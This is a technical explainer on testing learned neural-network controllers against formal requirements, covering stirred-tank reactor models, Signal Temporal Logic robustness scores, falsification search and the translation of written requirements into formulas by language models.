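# Testing learned controllers against formal requirements in vehicles, chemical plants and aerospace

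## Learned controllers and what it means to assure them

A controller is the part of a machine that repeatedly calculates what the machine should do next, such as how far to open a valve or how hard to brake. Engineers have traditionally designed controllers by hand, from equations and rules. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training instead. It is usually a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training program has set by trial and error in a simulation. Researchers have built learned controllers for cars, chemical reactors, engines and rockets. Assuring such a controller means giving good grounds, before and during its use, for believing that it will keep the physical system within safe limits. Control engineers call that system the plant, even when it is a car or a rocket.

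### The closed loop

A stirred-tank reactor makes a convenient picture. The version in MathWorks' *CSTR Model*, from the documentation of the company that makes MATLAB and Simulink, is a vessel of one cubic metre. Liquid containing a chemical A flows in at one cubic metre an hour and the mixed contents flow out at the same rate. Inside, A turns into B and gives off heat, and coolant runs through a jacket around the vessel. Two numbers describe the state of the tank, the concentration of A ($C_A$) and the temperature ($T$), and they change as follows:

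$$\frac{dC_A}{dt} = \frac{F}{V}(C_{Af} - C_A) - r, \qquad r = k_0\, e^{-E/RT}\, C_A$$

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{F}{V}(T_f - T) - \frac{\Delta H}{\rho C_p}\, r - \frac{UA}{\rho C_p V}(T - T_c)$$

The terms with $F/V$ describe the flow through the tank, which brings in feed of concentration $C_{Af}$ and temperature $T_f$. The reaction uses up A at rate $r$ and heats the liquid ($\Delta H$ is negative, so its term adds heat). The last term describes heat exchange with the jacket, whose coolant temperature $T_c$ is the only thing the controller can change. The exponential makes the reactor hard to control because it makes $r$ rise steeply with temperature. With MathWorks' parameter values, a given concentration of A reacts about 24 times as fast at 373 K as at 311 K. The faster reaction releases more heat, which speeds it up further unless the coolant removes that heat.

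The controller and the tank form a closed loop. A sensor measures the tank's temperature, which MathWorks describes as the usual single measurement because concentration is often hard to measure. The controller uses the reading to compute a coolant temperature, and an actuator, here the equipment that heats or cools the jacket fluid, brings the coolant to that temperature. The tank responds, the reading changes, and the cycle repeats, while the feed varies in ways that nobody chose. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same four parts (sensors, controller, actuators, plant) for learned controllers in general.

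Each output of a learned controller changes its next input, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next photograph. If a controller cools a tank slightly too little, its next command starts from a hotter tank, and the error may shrink or grow. This is why Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, find it hard to call a single action in a single state "safe" and recommend analysing the whole sequence of steps.

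### Three kinds of controller

A PID controller acts on the error, which is the difference between the measured value and the target. It adds three terms, proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far (the integral), and how fast the error is changing (the derivative). An engineer tunes the multiplier on each term. Most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), because most processes run near a steady state, where a linear approximation is often good enough. However, the same paper notes that the theory assumes linear behaviour, and that a PID controller can respect a maximum reactor temperature only indirectly, through careful tuning.

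Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to predict, at every step, the effects of various command sequences over a short horizon. The controller picks the best sequence that stays within the stated limits, applies the first command and repeats the calculation. According to MathWorks' *Chemical Engineering Applications*, MPC suits complex chemical processes because it handles these limits directly. In MathWorks' *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of Exothermic Chemical Reactor*, an MPC controller predicts six steps ahead and may change the coolant temperature by at most 5 degrees per step. It moves the tank from a state where little of reactant A reacts (8.57 kmol per cubic metre remains) to one where most of it does (2 kmol per cubic metre remains). The controller's model deliberately overstates how much heat speeds up the reaction, but the controller still reaches the target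 in the simulation.

Deep reinforcement learning produces a policy, which Imrie and colleagues define as a mapping from states to probability distributions over actions. It is called "deep" because a neural network computes the mapping. During training, the network receives the state of a simulated plant and outputs a command. The simulator then computes the next state, and a reward function written by the engineers scores the outcome. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favour commands that led to higher total scores. After many runs, the engineers install the best network as the controller.

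MPC already handles limits and nonlinear plants, but Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write that it struggles with highly nonlinear models, choices between discrete options, and uncertainty that is awkward to write into the optimisation. With a trained policy, the heavy computation is done during training, and the control computer only has to evaluate a network at each step. Training can also work from samples, without a full set of equations, but this advantage is limited because trial and error on a real reactor is dangerous. Training therefore normally happens in a simulator, which for a reactor is a process model that somebody had to build. Bloor and colleagues also note that process engineers expect a controller to guarantee a stable closed loop and eliminate lasting error from the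 target, and that standard reinforcement learning does neither by itself. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning does well in simulated process optimisation but rarely reaches production where safety is critical.

Public test cases are scarce because companies keep their models private. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark of nine systems in Simulink, a graphical tool for building models from connected blocks. Three are driving assistants: adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and automatic parking. The others are an exothermic stirred-tank reactor, a rocket landing, a fuel controller released by Toyota that holds an engine's air-to-fuel ratio, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Each came with a conventional controller, MPC in five cases and some form of PI or PID control in four. The researchers trained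 replacements with several reinforcement learning algorithms, but the replacements did not always perform better. The researchers looked for systems with open source code, good documentation and industrial complexity, but the nine come from MATLAB toolboxes and the research literature, and range from 56 blocks for the condenser to 919 for the water tank.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

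Safety-critical software is normally developed so that a reviewer can trace each requirement to a design, to lines of code and to tests, and back again. In aviation, the standard DO-178C formalises this practice. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who write from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describes where neural networks break this traceability. A network's behaviour comes from training rather than from written "shall" statements, and a reviewer can't tell which requirement a given weight serves by reading it.

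Code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly a program has been tested, also fails for networks. Suppose an ordinary program for the tank contains a line that opens the coolant valve fully above a certain temperature. If no test heats the tank that far, a coverage tool reports that the line has not run, and the testers know what they missed. A network has no such line because it carries out the same multiplications and additions on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage. The testers could reach that figure without learning how the network behaves when the tank is hot.

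One might hope to read the safety requirement off the reward function, since engineers do write that by hand. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why this fails. It describes a policy for a stirred tank, trained with the reward

$$r = \left(-w_u u^2 - w_c (C_A - C_{A,\mathrm{ref}})^2\right)\cdot \frac{e^{\alpha t/T}-1}{e^{\alpha}-1}$$

where $r$ is now the reward, $u$ is the valve opening, $C_{A,\mathrm{ref}}$ is the target concentration and $T$, in this formula only, is the length of the run. The first bracket penalises valve use and concentration error. The fraction makes late errors count more than early ones: with the paper's setting of $\alpha = 5$, an error halfway through the run costs less than 8% of what the same error costs at the end. Reactor temperature does not appear at all. A policy that sent the tank through a hot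 spike early on and then settled at the right concentration could score almost as well as one that never overheated it. That is no fault in the paper, which is after efficient operation, but nobody should mistake a high reward there for evidence of safety.

Adding a temperature penalty would help but would not close the gap. A reward is a sum, and training raises its average, so good performance in one respect can offset bad performance in another, whereas a hard safety limit applies to every run. In the cruise-control system of Song and colleagues, for example, the reward falls when the car gets too close to the one ahead and increases when it drives near the set speed. They warn that rewarding only some of the requirements may overshadow the rest. A variant of reinforcement learning treats limits as separate constraints, but Bloor and colleagues note that it typically enforces them only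 on average, which is insufficient for most engineering systems. Imrie and colleagues therefore derive the safety requirements first, from an analysis of hazards, and design the reward later. In their example, a delivery vehicle must not spend more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone, and this requirement stays the same however the engineers later adjust the reward.

Explicit limits can also disappear from the design. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) examined 62 controllers for the family of blocks that includes limiters, which clip a signal or cap its rate of change. They found such blocks in 10 of 31 conventional controllers and 4 of 31 AI-enabled ones, and in none of the 23 trained by deep reinforcement learning. They conclude that safety has moved out of the visible structure and into training.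 The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because the 23 models share one template, which makes them closer to one design than to 23, and because none of the six MPC controllers had such a block either. However, an engineer can still read a limit such as "5 degrees per step" in an MPC controller's settings, whereas a trained network has no such setting.

### Testing, proof and assurance

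A passed test shows only that the system met its requirement in that run. An engineer can simulate the tank with a hundred different feed patterns and see the temperature stay below its limit every time, but the next pattern may still push it over. Falsification uses a search algorithm to look for inputs that drive the system towards a violation. Finding one proves that the simulated system fails its requirement, but if the search finds none, either the requirement holds or the search may have missed a violation.

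A proof covers every case in a stated set, such as every feed concentration and starting temperature within given bounds. Proof methods are hard to apply to large systems, and Song and colleagues remarked in 2022 that researchers usually evaluated them on simple examples for this reason. A proof also applies only to the equations that model the plant. If deposits build up in the real cooling jacket and it removes less heat than the model assumes, the tank may overheat even though the proof is correct.

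Assurance is the wider job of arguing that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with tests and proofs among the evidence. The argument must also cover how well the simulator matches the tank, what happens when the thermometer fails, and what takes over if the network behaves incorrectly. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, adds training to this list, because a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. EASA calls this part learning assurance, and *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes it as the agency's equivalent of development assurance for traditional software.

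Most of the test evidence comes from simulation, which engineers run at three levels. With the model in the loop, controller and plant are both models inside one tool, as in the nine-system benchmark. With software in the loop, the code intended for release replaces the controller model and runs on an ordinary computer against the same simulated plant. This exposes translation errors, such as weights rounded to too few digits. With hardware in the loop, that code runs on the real control computer, which exchanges signals with a second machine simulating the plant in real time. This also exposes late outputs and faulty interfaces. These steps matter for networks because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, training uses powerful machines and programming languages that may not suit an embedded flight computer, and changing platforms can subtly alter results. Because the plant is simulated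 at all three levels, an error in its model, such as a wrong heat-transfer coefficient, can go unnoticed.

All of this evidence holds for some range of conditions, which the engineers have to state. The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the controller may run. For the tank, it covers the permitted feed concentrations, feed temperatures and coolant temperatures, and the phases of production. MathWorks fits four parameters of its reactor model with the feed near 10 kmol per cubic metre and 298 K and the coolant between 273 and 322 K. A domain that extended far beyond those values would rely on the model in conditions not covered by this fit. The network's domain can be narrower than the whole system's, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) defines the two separately. For instance, a reactor has to start up and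 shut down, but its operators might use a PID controller during those phases and the network only between them. EASA suggests that regulators also ask what the system should not be used for.

### The order of work

Engineers first write the requirement as a formula that a recorded run either satisfies or violates. They then search in simulation for an input that makes the controller violate it. If they find one, they repair the controller, often by retraining, and search again. If they don't, and the controller and plant are small enough, they may try to prove that the controller meets the requirement. Next they judge how strong the evidence is, including how much the simulator may differ from the real plant. Operation begins in stages, with a conventional controller ready to take over. *DEPLOY-RL* describes a decision rule with the outcomes deploy, abstain and no-go, and PID or MPC as the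 fallback. The six stages that Imrie and colleagues set out, from safety scoping to deployment, follow much the same order, and a requirement that fails at verification can send engineers back to the training plan. Where the law requires a regulator's approval, as in aviation, engineers must obtain it before the system enters service. EASA recommends early informal technical talks with applicants to avoid late surprises in certification.

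## Writing safety requirements as formulas and scoring runs against them

A safety requirement usually starts as a sentence about something that must not happen, such as "the reaction must not run away" for the stirred tank. A program cannot check a recorded run against that sentence, because the recording holds only numbers such as temperatures and flow rates. Engineers therefore rewrite the sentence as a formula about those numbers. This takes several decisions, each of which can lose part of the sentence's meaning.

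### From a hazard to a formula

The hazard in the tank is a reaction that heats the liquid faster than the jacket can cool it. The engineer first needs a signal that reveals this. The rate of heat release would be the most direct one, but the tank has only a thermometer, so temperature has to stand in for it. Next comes a threshold. Suppose that calculations put the dangerous region a little above 380 K and the engineer sets the limit at 380 K. Last comes a time window, the period in which the limit applies. The tank takes an hour to exchange its contents, so suppose that a run lasts 30 hours and that the limit applies throughout:

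$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,(T \le 380)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ stands for "globally", and the formula means that the temperature is at most 380 K at every moment from hour 0 to hour 30. The tank model comes from MathWorks, but the temperature limit, the run length and the run results quoted below are invented for illustration. Later sections use the same example.

Another engineer could have made a different choice at each step. A limit on how fast the temperature rises would give an earlier warning. A window starting at hour 5 would exclude high temperatures at the start of the run.

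### Syntax and the robustness value

The notation is Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over stated time windows. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) builds every formula from five pieces. The constant "true" and a comparison, written $\mu$, are formulas on their own. The other three make larger formulas out of smaller ones: $\neg\varphi$ ("not $\varphi$"), $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ ("$\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$") and $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ ("$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$").

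The smallest building block, $\mu$, is an inequality $h(\mathbf{x}(t)) \ge 0$, where $\mathbf{x}(t)$ holds the recorded signals at time $t$. The temperature limit takes this form with $h = 380 - T$. The until operator $\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}$ requires $\varphi_2$ to be true at some time between $a$ and $b$ from now, and $\varphi_1$ to hold until then. "Eventually", $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi$, is short for $\text{true}\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$. "Globally", $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi$, is short for $\neg\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\neg\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ holds throughout the window. "If $\varphi_1$ then $\varphi_2$", written $\varphi_1 \to \varphi_2$, means that $\varphi_1$ is false or $\varphi_2$ is true.

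A formula of this kind sorts runs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. STL also gives each run a number, the robustness value $\rho$, which measures by how much. The definition works upwards from the smallest parts of the formula:

$$\rho(\mu,\mathbf{x},t) = h(\mathbf{x}(t)), \qquad \rho(\neg\varphi,\mathbf{x},t) = -\rho(\varphi,\mathbf{x},t)$$

$$\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\mathbf{x},t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,\mathbf{x},t),\ \rho(\varphi_2,\mathbf{x},t)\big)$$

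$$\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\mathbf{x},t) = \sup_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,\mathbf{x},t'), \qquad \rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\mathbf{x},t) = \inf_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,\mathbf{x},t')$$

$$\rho(\varphi_1\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\varphi_2,\mathbf{x},t) = \sup_{s\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\big(m(s),\ \rho(\varphi_2,\mathbf{x},s)\big), \qquad m(s) = \inf_{r\in[t,s]}\rho(\varphi_1,\mathbf{x},r)$$

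Sup and inf are, in effect, the largest and smallest values in the stated interval, so $m(s)$ is the smallest value of $\varphi_1$ up to time $s$. An "and" takes the smaller of its two values, and "globally" takes the smallest value over its interval. An "or" takes the larger of its two values, so the implication $\varphi_1\to\varphi_2$ scores $\max(-\rho(\varphi_1), \rho(\varphi_2))$. A run with a positive score satisfies the formula, and a run with a negative score violates it. If the tank peaks at 377.5 K, the temperature formula scores 2.5.

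Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through a case that many falsification tools use as a test. The plant is a Simulink model of a car with an automatic transmission. It starts at rest, and the tester chooses the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325) over 50 seconds. The requirement is that the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds:

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} \le 120), \qquad \rho = 120 - \sup_{t\in[0,20]}\text{speed}(t)$$

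Seven evenly spaced control points define the throttle signal. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 inside the window, and the run scores about +0.4. With full throttle at all seven, the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, and the run scores about −0.2, which makes it a counterexample. The scores are close because the two inputs are identical until the third control point, at 16.7 seconds, shortly before the window closes.

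In the run that passes, the car exceeds 120 just after second 20, but the score is still positive because the formula does not cover that moment. The score also does not reflect how long a violation lasts, so a car that touched 120.2 for an instant and one that held 120.2 for ten seconds would both score −0.2. A peak of exactly 120 scores zero, which does not show whether the run passes or fails. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues write the limit as "at most 120", so that run passes. It fails under the limit of "below 120" that Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) use in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, the results of a yearly contest between falsification tools.

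Operators can be nested, as in a competition requirement for a neural network that holds a levitating magnet at a commanded position. Write $e$ for the distance between the magnet and that position, and $\delta$ for the tolerance (0.005 plus 3% of the commanded value). The formula is then

$$\mathbf{G}_{[1,37]}\big(e > \delta \;\to\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}(e < \delta)\big)$$

Whenever the magnet is out of tolerance, it must return within two seconds and then stay in tolerance for one second. A monitoring program evaluates this requirement from the inside out. For each possible moment of return, it finds the worst value of $\delta - e$ over the following second, then keeps the best of these values within the two seconds allowed. It combines that value with the one for the "if" part. The score is the worst combined result between seconds 1 and 37. The recording must therefore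 last 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 seconds, which is the length Khandait and colleagues set for this model.

### Five patterns and what they leave out

Song and colleagues took the requirements for their nine-system benchmark from the systems' documentation and sorted them into five patterns. These are the formulas for three of the systems, with $d_{rel}$ the distance to the car ahead, $d_{safe}$ the safe distance, $v_{ego}$ the car's own speed and $v_{set}$ the speed that the driver has set:

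| Pattern | General form | Cruise control | Reactor | Rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | $\mathbf{G}_I\,\varphi$ | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,50]}(d_{rel} \ge d_{safe})$ | $\mathbf{G}_{[25,30]}(\lvert error\rvert \le 0.5)$ | $\mathbf{G}_{[14.8,15]}(\lvert error\rvert \le 0.5)$ |
| Soft safety | $\mathbf{G}_I\,\varphi$ | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,50]}(v_{ego} \le v_{set})$ | $\mathbf{G}_{[25,30]}(\lvert error\rvert = 0)$ | $\mathbf{G}_{[14.8,15]}(\lvert error\rvert = 0)$ |
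| Steady state | $\mathbf{F}_I\mathbf{G}_{I'}\,\varphi$ | $\mathbf{F}_{[0,50]}\mathbf{G}_{[0,40]}(d_{rel} \ge d_{safe}+0.2)$ | $\mathbf{F}_{[25,30]}\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}(\lvert error\rvert \le 0.4)$ | none |
| Resilience | $\mathbf{G}_I(\varphi \to \mathbf{F}_{I'}\,\psi)$ | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,50]}(d_{rel} < d_{safe}+0.2 \to \mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}(d_{rel} \ge d_{safe}+0.2))$ | none | none |
| Liveness | $\mathbf{F}_I\,\varphi$ | $\mathbf{F}_{[0,50]}(v_{ego} \ge 1)$ | none | $\mathbf{F}_{[0,15]}(\lvert v\rvert \ge 0.1)$ |

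Hard safety requirements must hold in every run. Soft safety requirements have the same form, but nobody expects a controller to satisfy them. For example, keeping the error at exactly zero for five seconds is hardly possible. Song and colleagues therefore record the average and largest deviations from these requirements. Steady state requires the system to settle and stay settled for a given time. Resilience requires it to recover quickly after a disturbance. Liveness requirements are needed because a controller can meet safety requirements by doing nothing, such as leaving a car parked so that it never gets too close to the one ahead.

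The cruise-control liveness formula protects only weakly against a passive controller, because a single instant at speed 1 satisfies it. A car could start at a comfortable distance, roll briefly, then brake to a standstill and stay there while the lead car drives away, and it would still satisfy all five formulas. The competition's pacemaker requirement protects better because the device must count at least 8 paces in ten seconds, and never more than 15. The cruise-control resilience formula has a similar gap to the liveness formula, because the distance only has to be safe once within each second. The distance could become unsafe again immediately and still pass, whereas the magnet has to stay in tolerance for a full second.

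The table of formulas does not define "error", and the meaning of that word determines what the windows for the reactor and the rocket leave out. For the steam condenser, Song and colleagues use it for the gap between the actual and the desired pressure. The reactor's stated goal is to change the conversion rate and the rocket's is to land on a target position, so "error" probably means the distance from the target concentration for the reactor and from the target position for the rocket.

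If that is right, the reactor's hard-safety formula requires the concentration to be near its target from second 25 to second 30, but sets no condition on the first 25 seconds and none on temperature at any time. The late start is reasonable because the concentration will be far from its target while the tank is changing from one level to another. But that is also when a reactor is likely to overheat. A run with a dangerous temperature spike at second 10 would satisfy every formula in the reactor's column if the concentration then stayed near its target from second 25 to second 30.

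The rocket's hard-safety formula covers the last 0.2 seconds of a 15-second flight. A rocket can stay within 0.5 of its target for that time and still cross from one side of it to the other, at an average speed of up to 5 units of length per second. None of the rocket's formulas limits its speed or tilt at touchdown, and the liveness formula only requires it to move at some point. The benchmark can still be used to compare controllers or search tools, which is what Song and colleagues built it for, but passing S1, their label for hard safety, does not show that a controller is safe.

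### When one requirement hides another

The running example can repair the reactor's formula by adding the temperature limit to it. In hours, with MathWorks' target of 2 kmol of A per cubic metre, the combined requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[25,30]}(\lvert C_A - 2\rvert \le 0.5)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(T \le 380)$$

Suppose the worst late concentration error in one run is 0.46, which leaves a margin of 0.04, and the temperature peaks at 377.5 K, which leaves a margin of 2.5 K. The score is $\min(0.04,\ 2.5) = 0.04$. In a second run the worst late concentration error is the same, but the temperature peaks at 379.9 K, only 0.1 K below its limit. The score is still $\min(0.04,\ 0.1) = 0.04$. With this concentration error, the temperature affects the score only when its margin falls below 0.04 K.

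The sign is still correct in both runs, but the score doesn't reflect how much closer the second run is to a violation. This can misdirect a search algorithm that uses the score to select the next test. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem and cite engine revolutions and road speed as a typical pair. One of the competition's transmission requirements shows how severe it can be: if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below speed 35 for the first four seconds. In a run where the engine reaches 3,200, the "if" part fails by 200, so the implication scores at least 200. The score is the same whether the car was doing 30 or 60 by then.

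One remedy is to normalise the margins by dividing each by a typical size for its signal. With the concentration margin divided by 0.5 and the temperature margin by 10 K, the first run scores $\min(0.08,\ 0.25) = 0.08$ and the second $\min(0.08,\ 0.01) = 0.01$. The hotter run now correctly scores worse, but this depends on the divisors somebody chooses. If the engineer had divided the temperature margin by 1 K, the second run would have scored $\min(0.08,\ 0.1) = 0.08$, and the temperature would again have had no effect on the score. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also mention definitions that replace the minimum and maximum with smooth combinations, mainly for methods that need gradients. Those would still mix kelvins with kilomoles unless somebody scaled the signals first.

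ForeSee, one of the competing tools, avoids the comparison. Its QB-robustness (from "quantitative" and "Boolean") computes margins only along a chosen path through the formula and treats the rest as either satisfied or violated. For the tank, ForeSee could follow the temperature part, and the score would then drop from 2.5 to 0.1 between the two runs regardless of the concentration margin. Khandait and colleagues note that some choices of path reduce the scale problem more than others, so ForeSee makes the choice part of its search.

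### Missed samples, rounded numbers and untested conditions

Checking a run against a correct formula can still give the wrong result, because computers record signals at separate points in time. If the tank's log has one temperature per hour, a 20-minute spike can fall between two entries and be missed. A tool can also report a violation that didn't happen. A run violates "eventually $\varphi$" only if $\varphi$ is false throughout the window, so a tool that checks only the sample points may report a violation when $\varphi$ was briefly true between two of them. FalCAuN, another tool in the competition, evaluates formulas on discretised signals, and the organisers' independent check could not confirm some of its counterexamples for this reason. Its current version can also track the highest and lowest values between points, which removes the discrepancy as long as the formula has no nested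 time operators.

Coarse sampling can even keep a requirement from being tested. One requirement for the engine's fuel controller applies after a sudden pedal movement, which the formula defines as the throttle angle rising from below 8.8 degrees to above 40 degrees within 0.05 seconds. A log with one entry every 0.1 seconds cannot show such a movement, because each 0.05-second window contains at most one entry. The "if" part of the formula is then never true, so every run passes. The competition uses a step of 0.01 seconds for its models.

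Rounding can make a correct counterexample invalid when it is saved to a file. The fuel controller has a normal mode for throttle angles below 61.2 degrees and a power mode for angles of 61.2 and above, with separate requirements for each. The team behind the tool ARIsTEO submitted counterexamples for the normal mode, and the organisers' checker rejected some inputs because the angle was exactly 61.2. The original angles were slightly smaller, but they were rounded up when exported to a text file with a limited number of digits. Khandait and colleagues concluded that the team and the checker were both right.

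A run can pass a safety requirement simply because nothing triggered it. *Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications for Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and colleagues, 2020) describes test specifications, modelled on Volvo's own, that address this by pairing every safety requirement with one or more activation requirements. In the simplest example, the safety requirement is that the speed stays below 120, and the activation requirement is that it exceeds 100 at some point. A run that breaks the safety requirement reveals a fault. A run that reaches 110 exercises the requirement and belongs in the test suite, while one that never exceeds 100 passes but is of no interest for this requirement.

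These specifications are also far larger than the ones researchers usually publish. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues derived 17 formulas from seven requirement models, and the longest has 1,562 operators. Evaluating that one took 2.6 seconds per run on their computer, ten times as long as simulating the car. To protect company secrets, they adapted the specifications to the public transmission model without trying to make them meaningful for it. The adapted specifications show the size and structure of industrial requirements, but readers cannot use them to judge whether Volvo's requirements are right.

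With so many requirements, some may contradict each other. For example, one formula might require the tank's coolant to be at or below 290 K whenever the tank is above 375 K, while another requires it to be at or above 295 K whenever more than 3 kmol of A per cubic metre remains. Each might be reasonable alone, but no controller can satisfy both when the tank is that hot and has that much A left. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficiently checking a set of STL requirements for such conflicts as an important open problem.

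### Can people read the formulas?

Researchers often defend formal specifications by saying that people can read them, unlike a network's weights. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but its own authors. They then showed 62 people the starting position of a simple grid-based game of capture the flag and an STL specification for one team's moves. Participants had to judge whether every plan allowed by the specification would win, some allowed plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy the specification.

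On average the participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time could have expected about 50%. Participants did well on valid specifications and badly on those that permitted a losing plan, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found a plan that won. This mistake is dangerous when reviewing a safety requirement, because the reviewer approves a formula that permits unsafe behavior.

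Neither an indented English version nor a decision tree was significantly better than the raw formula. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident whether or not they were right. Only 13 participants knew formal methods, the game was new to everybody, and Siu and colleagues decline to generalize the percentages to real validation work. A control engineer who has worked with one reactor for ten years will presumably do better on that reactor. But the formulas had at most 49 symbols, far fewer than Volvo's.

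### Getting from written requirements to formulas

One way to reduce mistakes is to generate the formulas automatically, so that engineers don't have to write them. In NASA's FRET (the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), engineers write requirements in restricted English with set places for the component, the condition, the timing and the required response, and the tool translates them into temporal-logic formulas. Volvo's engineers draw their requirements as Simulink diagrams, a format they already know, and can evaluate them whenever they simulate the car. A program then translates the diagrams into STL. Lidén Eddeland (2022), in *On Falsification of Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied this kind of translation to real Volvo models.

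Language models can translate requirements from ordinary prose into formulas, but they often make mistakes. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese. Of these, 73% need a calculation first, such as converting half an hour to 1,800 seconds or 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. The paper's own system, a small model that hands such conversions to calculation tools, produced exactly the reference formula for 51% of the English requirements, compared with 26% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Exact matching counts a correct formula as wrong if it uses a different variable name. When people instead judged the meaning of 100 English translations, both systems scored 53%. The general-purpose models often invented operators, got unit conversions wrong or picked the wrong signal.

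Ye and Yin (2026) report much higher accuracy in *Feedback Makes Perfect*. They tested seven Qwen models on 500 expert-written requirements for driver assistance, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The best models translated about 89% correctly on the first attempt. The requirements and scoring differ from ReasonSTL's, so the gap between 53% and 89% doesn't measure progress.

Their main idea is to translate each formula back into plain language so that the person who wrote the requirement can compare it with what they meant. One requirement was that a projector room's blackout blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". A small model produced $\mathbf{F}_{[0,300]}(\text{closed})$, which was translated back as closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". After a correction in ordinary English, the model replaced $\mathbf{F}$ with $\mathbf{G}$. With up to ten such rounds,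 the four strongest models reached between 98.0% and 99.2%. One of them reached 98% with specific corrections but only 88% when it was told just that its formula was wrong and to try again. Two smaller models gained the most, about 30 points each, but ended at only 48% and 76%, and the smallest model barely improved. The model that ended at 48% repeated the same incomplete formula for a delivery robot from the fourth round to the tenth, although each correction listed the missing parts.

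In the main experiment, another language model played the user. Ye and Yin had experts review 634 formulas that this model had accepted, and the experts found 629 correct. They also ran 280 sessions with real users, who accepted a formula in 92.5% to 100% of sessions with the four strongest models. Those percentages measure only acceptance, and Siu and colleagues found that people tend to approve specifications and that an English version did not make them more accurate. Comparing a sentence with one's own intention is probably easier than working out everything a formula permits, so the users may well have been right in most cases. But it is also a narrower check. A user who read a back-translation of the benchmark's reactor formula would learn that the error must stay within 0.5 from second 25 to second 30, but would still have to know the reactor well enough to ask about the first 25 seconds.

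## Searching for inputs that break a requirement

Once a requirement has a score, finding a violation becomes a minimisation problem. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues treat the simulator as a function $\mathcal{M}$ that turns an initial state $x_0$ and an input signal $u$ into a recorded run, and state the task as

$$\min_{(x_0,\,u)}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\ \mathcal{M}(x_0,u),\ 0\big)$$

The search looks for the starting point and input that give the lowest robustness value. It can stop as soon as it finds a pair that scores below zero, because that pair is already a counterexample. For the stirred tank, $x_0$ is the concentration and temperature at hour 0, and $u$ is the external disturbances during the run, such as changes in the feed temperature. The coolant temperature is not part of $u$, because it is set by the controller, which is part of $\mathcal{M}$.

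Falsification tools mostly treat the controller and plant as a black box. They run an input, compute its score and use that score to choose the next input. Minimisation methods that follow a function's slope rarely work here, because the minima and maxima in the definition of $\rho$ give it kinks and flat stretches, and large simulators seldom provide slopes. Methods that inspect the network itself come later.

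### Turning a signal into ten numbers

A signal has a value at every instant, which is too many values for an algorithm to choose individually. Tools instead describe the signal with a few control points and fill in the rest by a fixed rule. In the transmission example, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven throttle values and three brake values, evenly spaced over 50 seconds and joined by smooth curves. Each input is then a point in $[0,100]^7 \times [0,325]^3$, so the algorithm only has to search for ten numbers that break the requirement.

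This choice determines which failures the search can find. The three brake values apply at seconds 0, 25 and 50, and the curve between two neighbouring values only rises or only falls, so the search space excludes a brief tap of the brake at second 10. If the car fails only after such a tap, changing the search algorithm or running more simulations will not reveal the failure.

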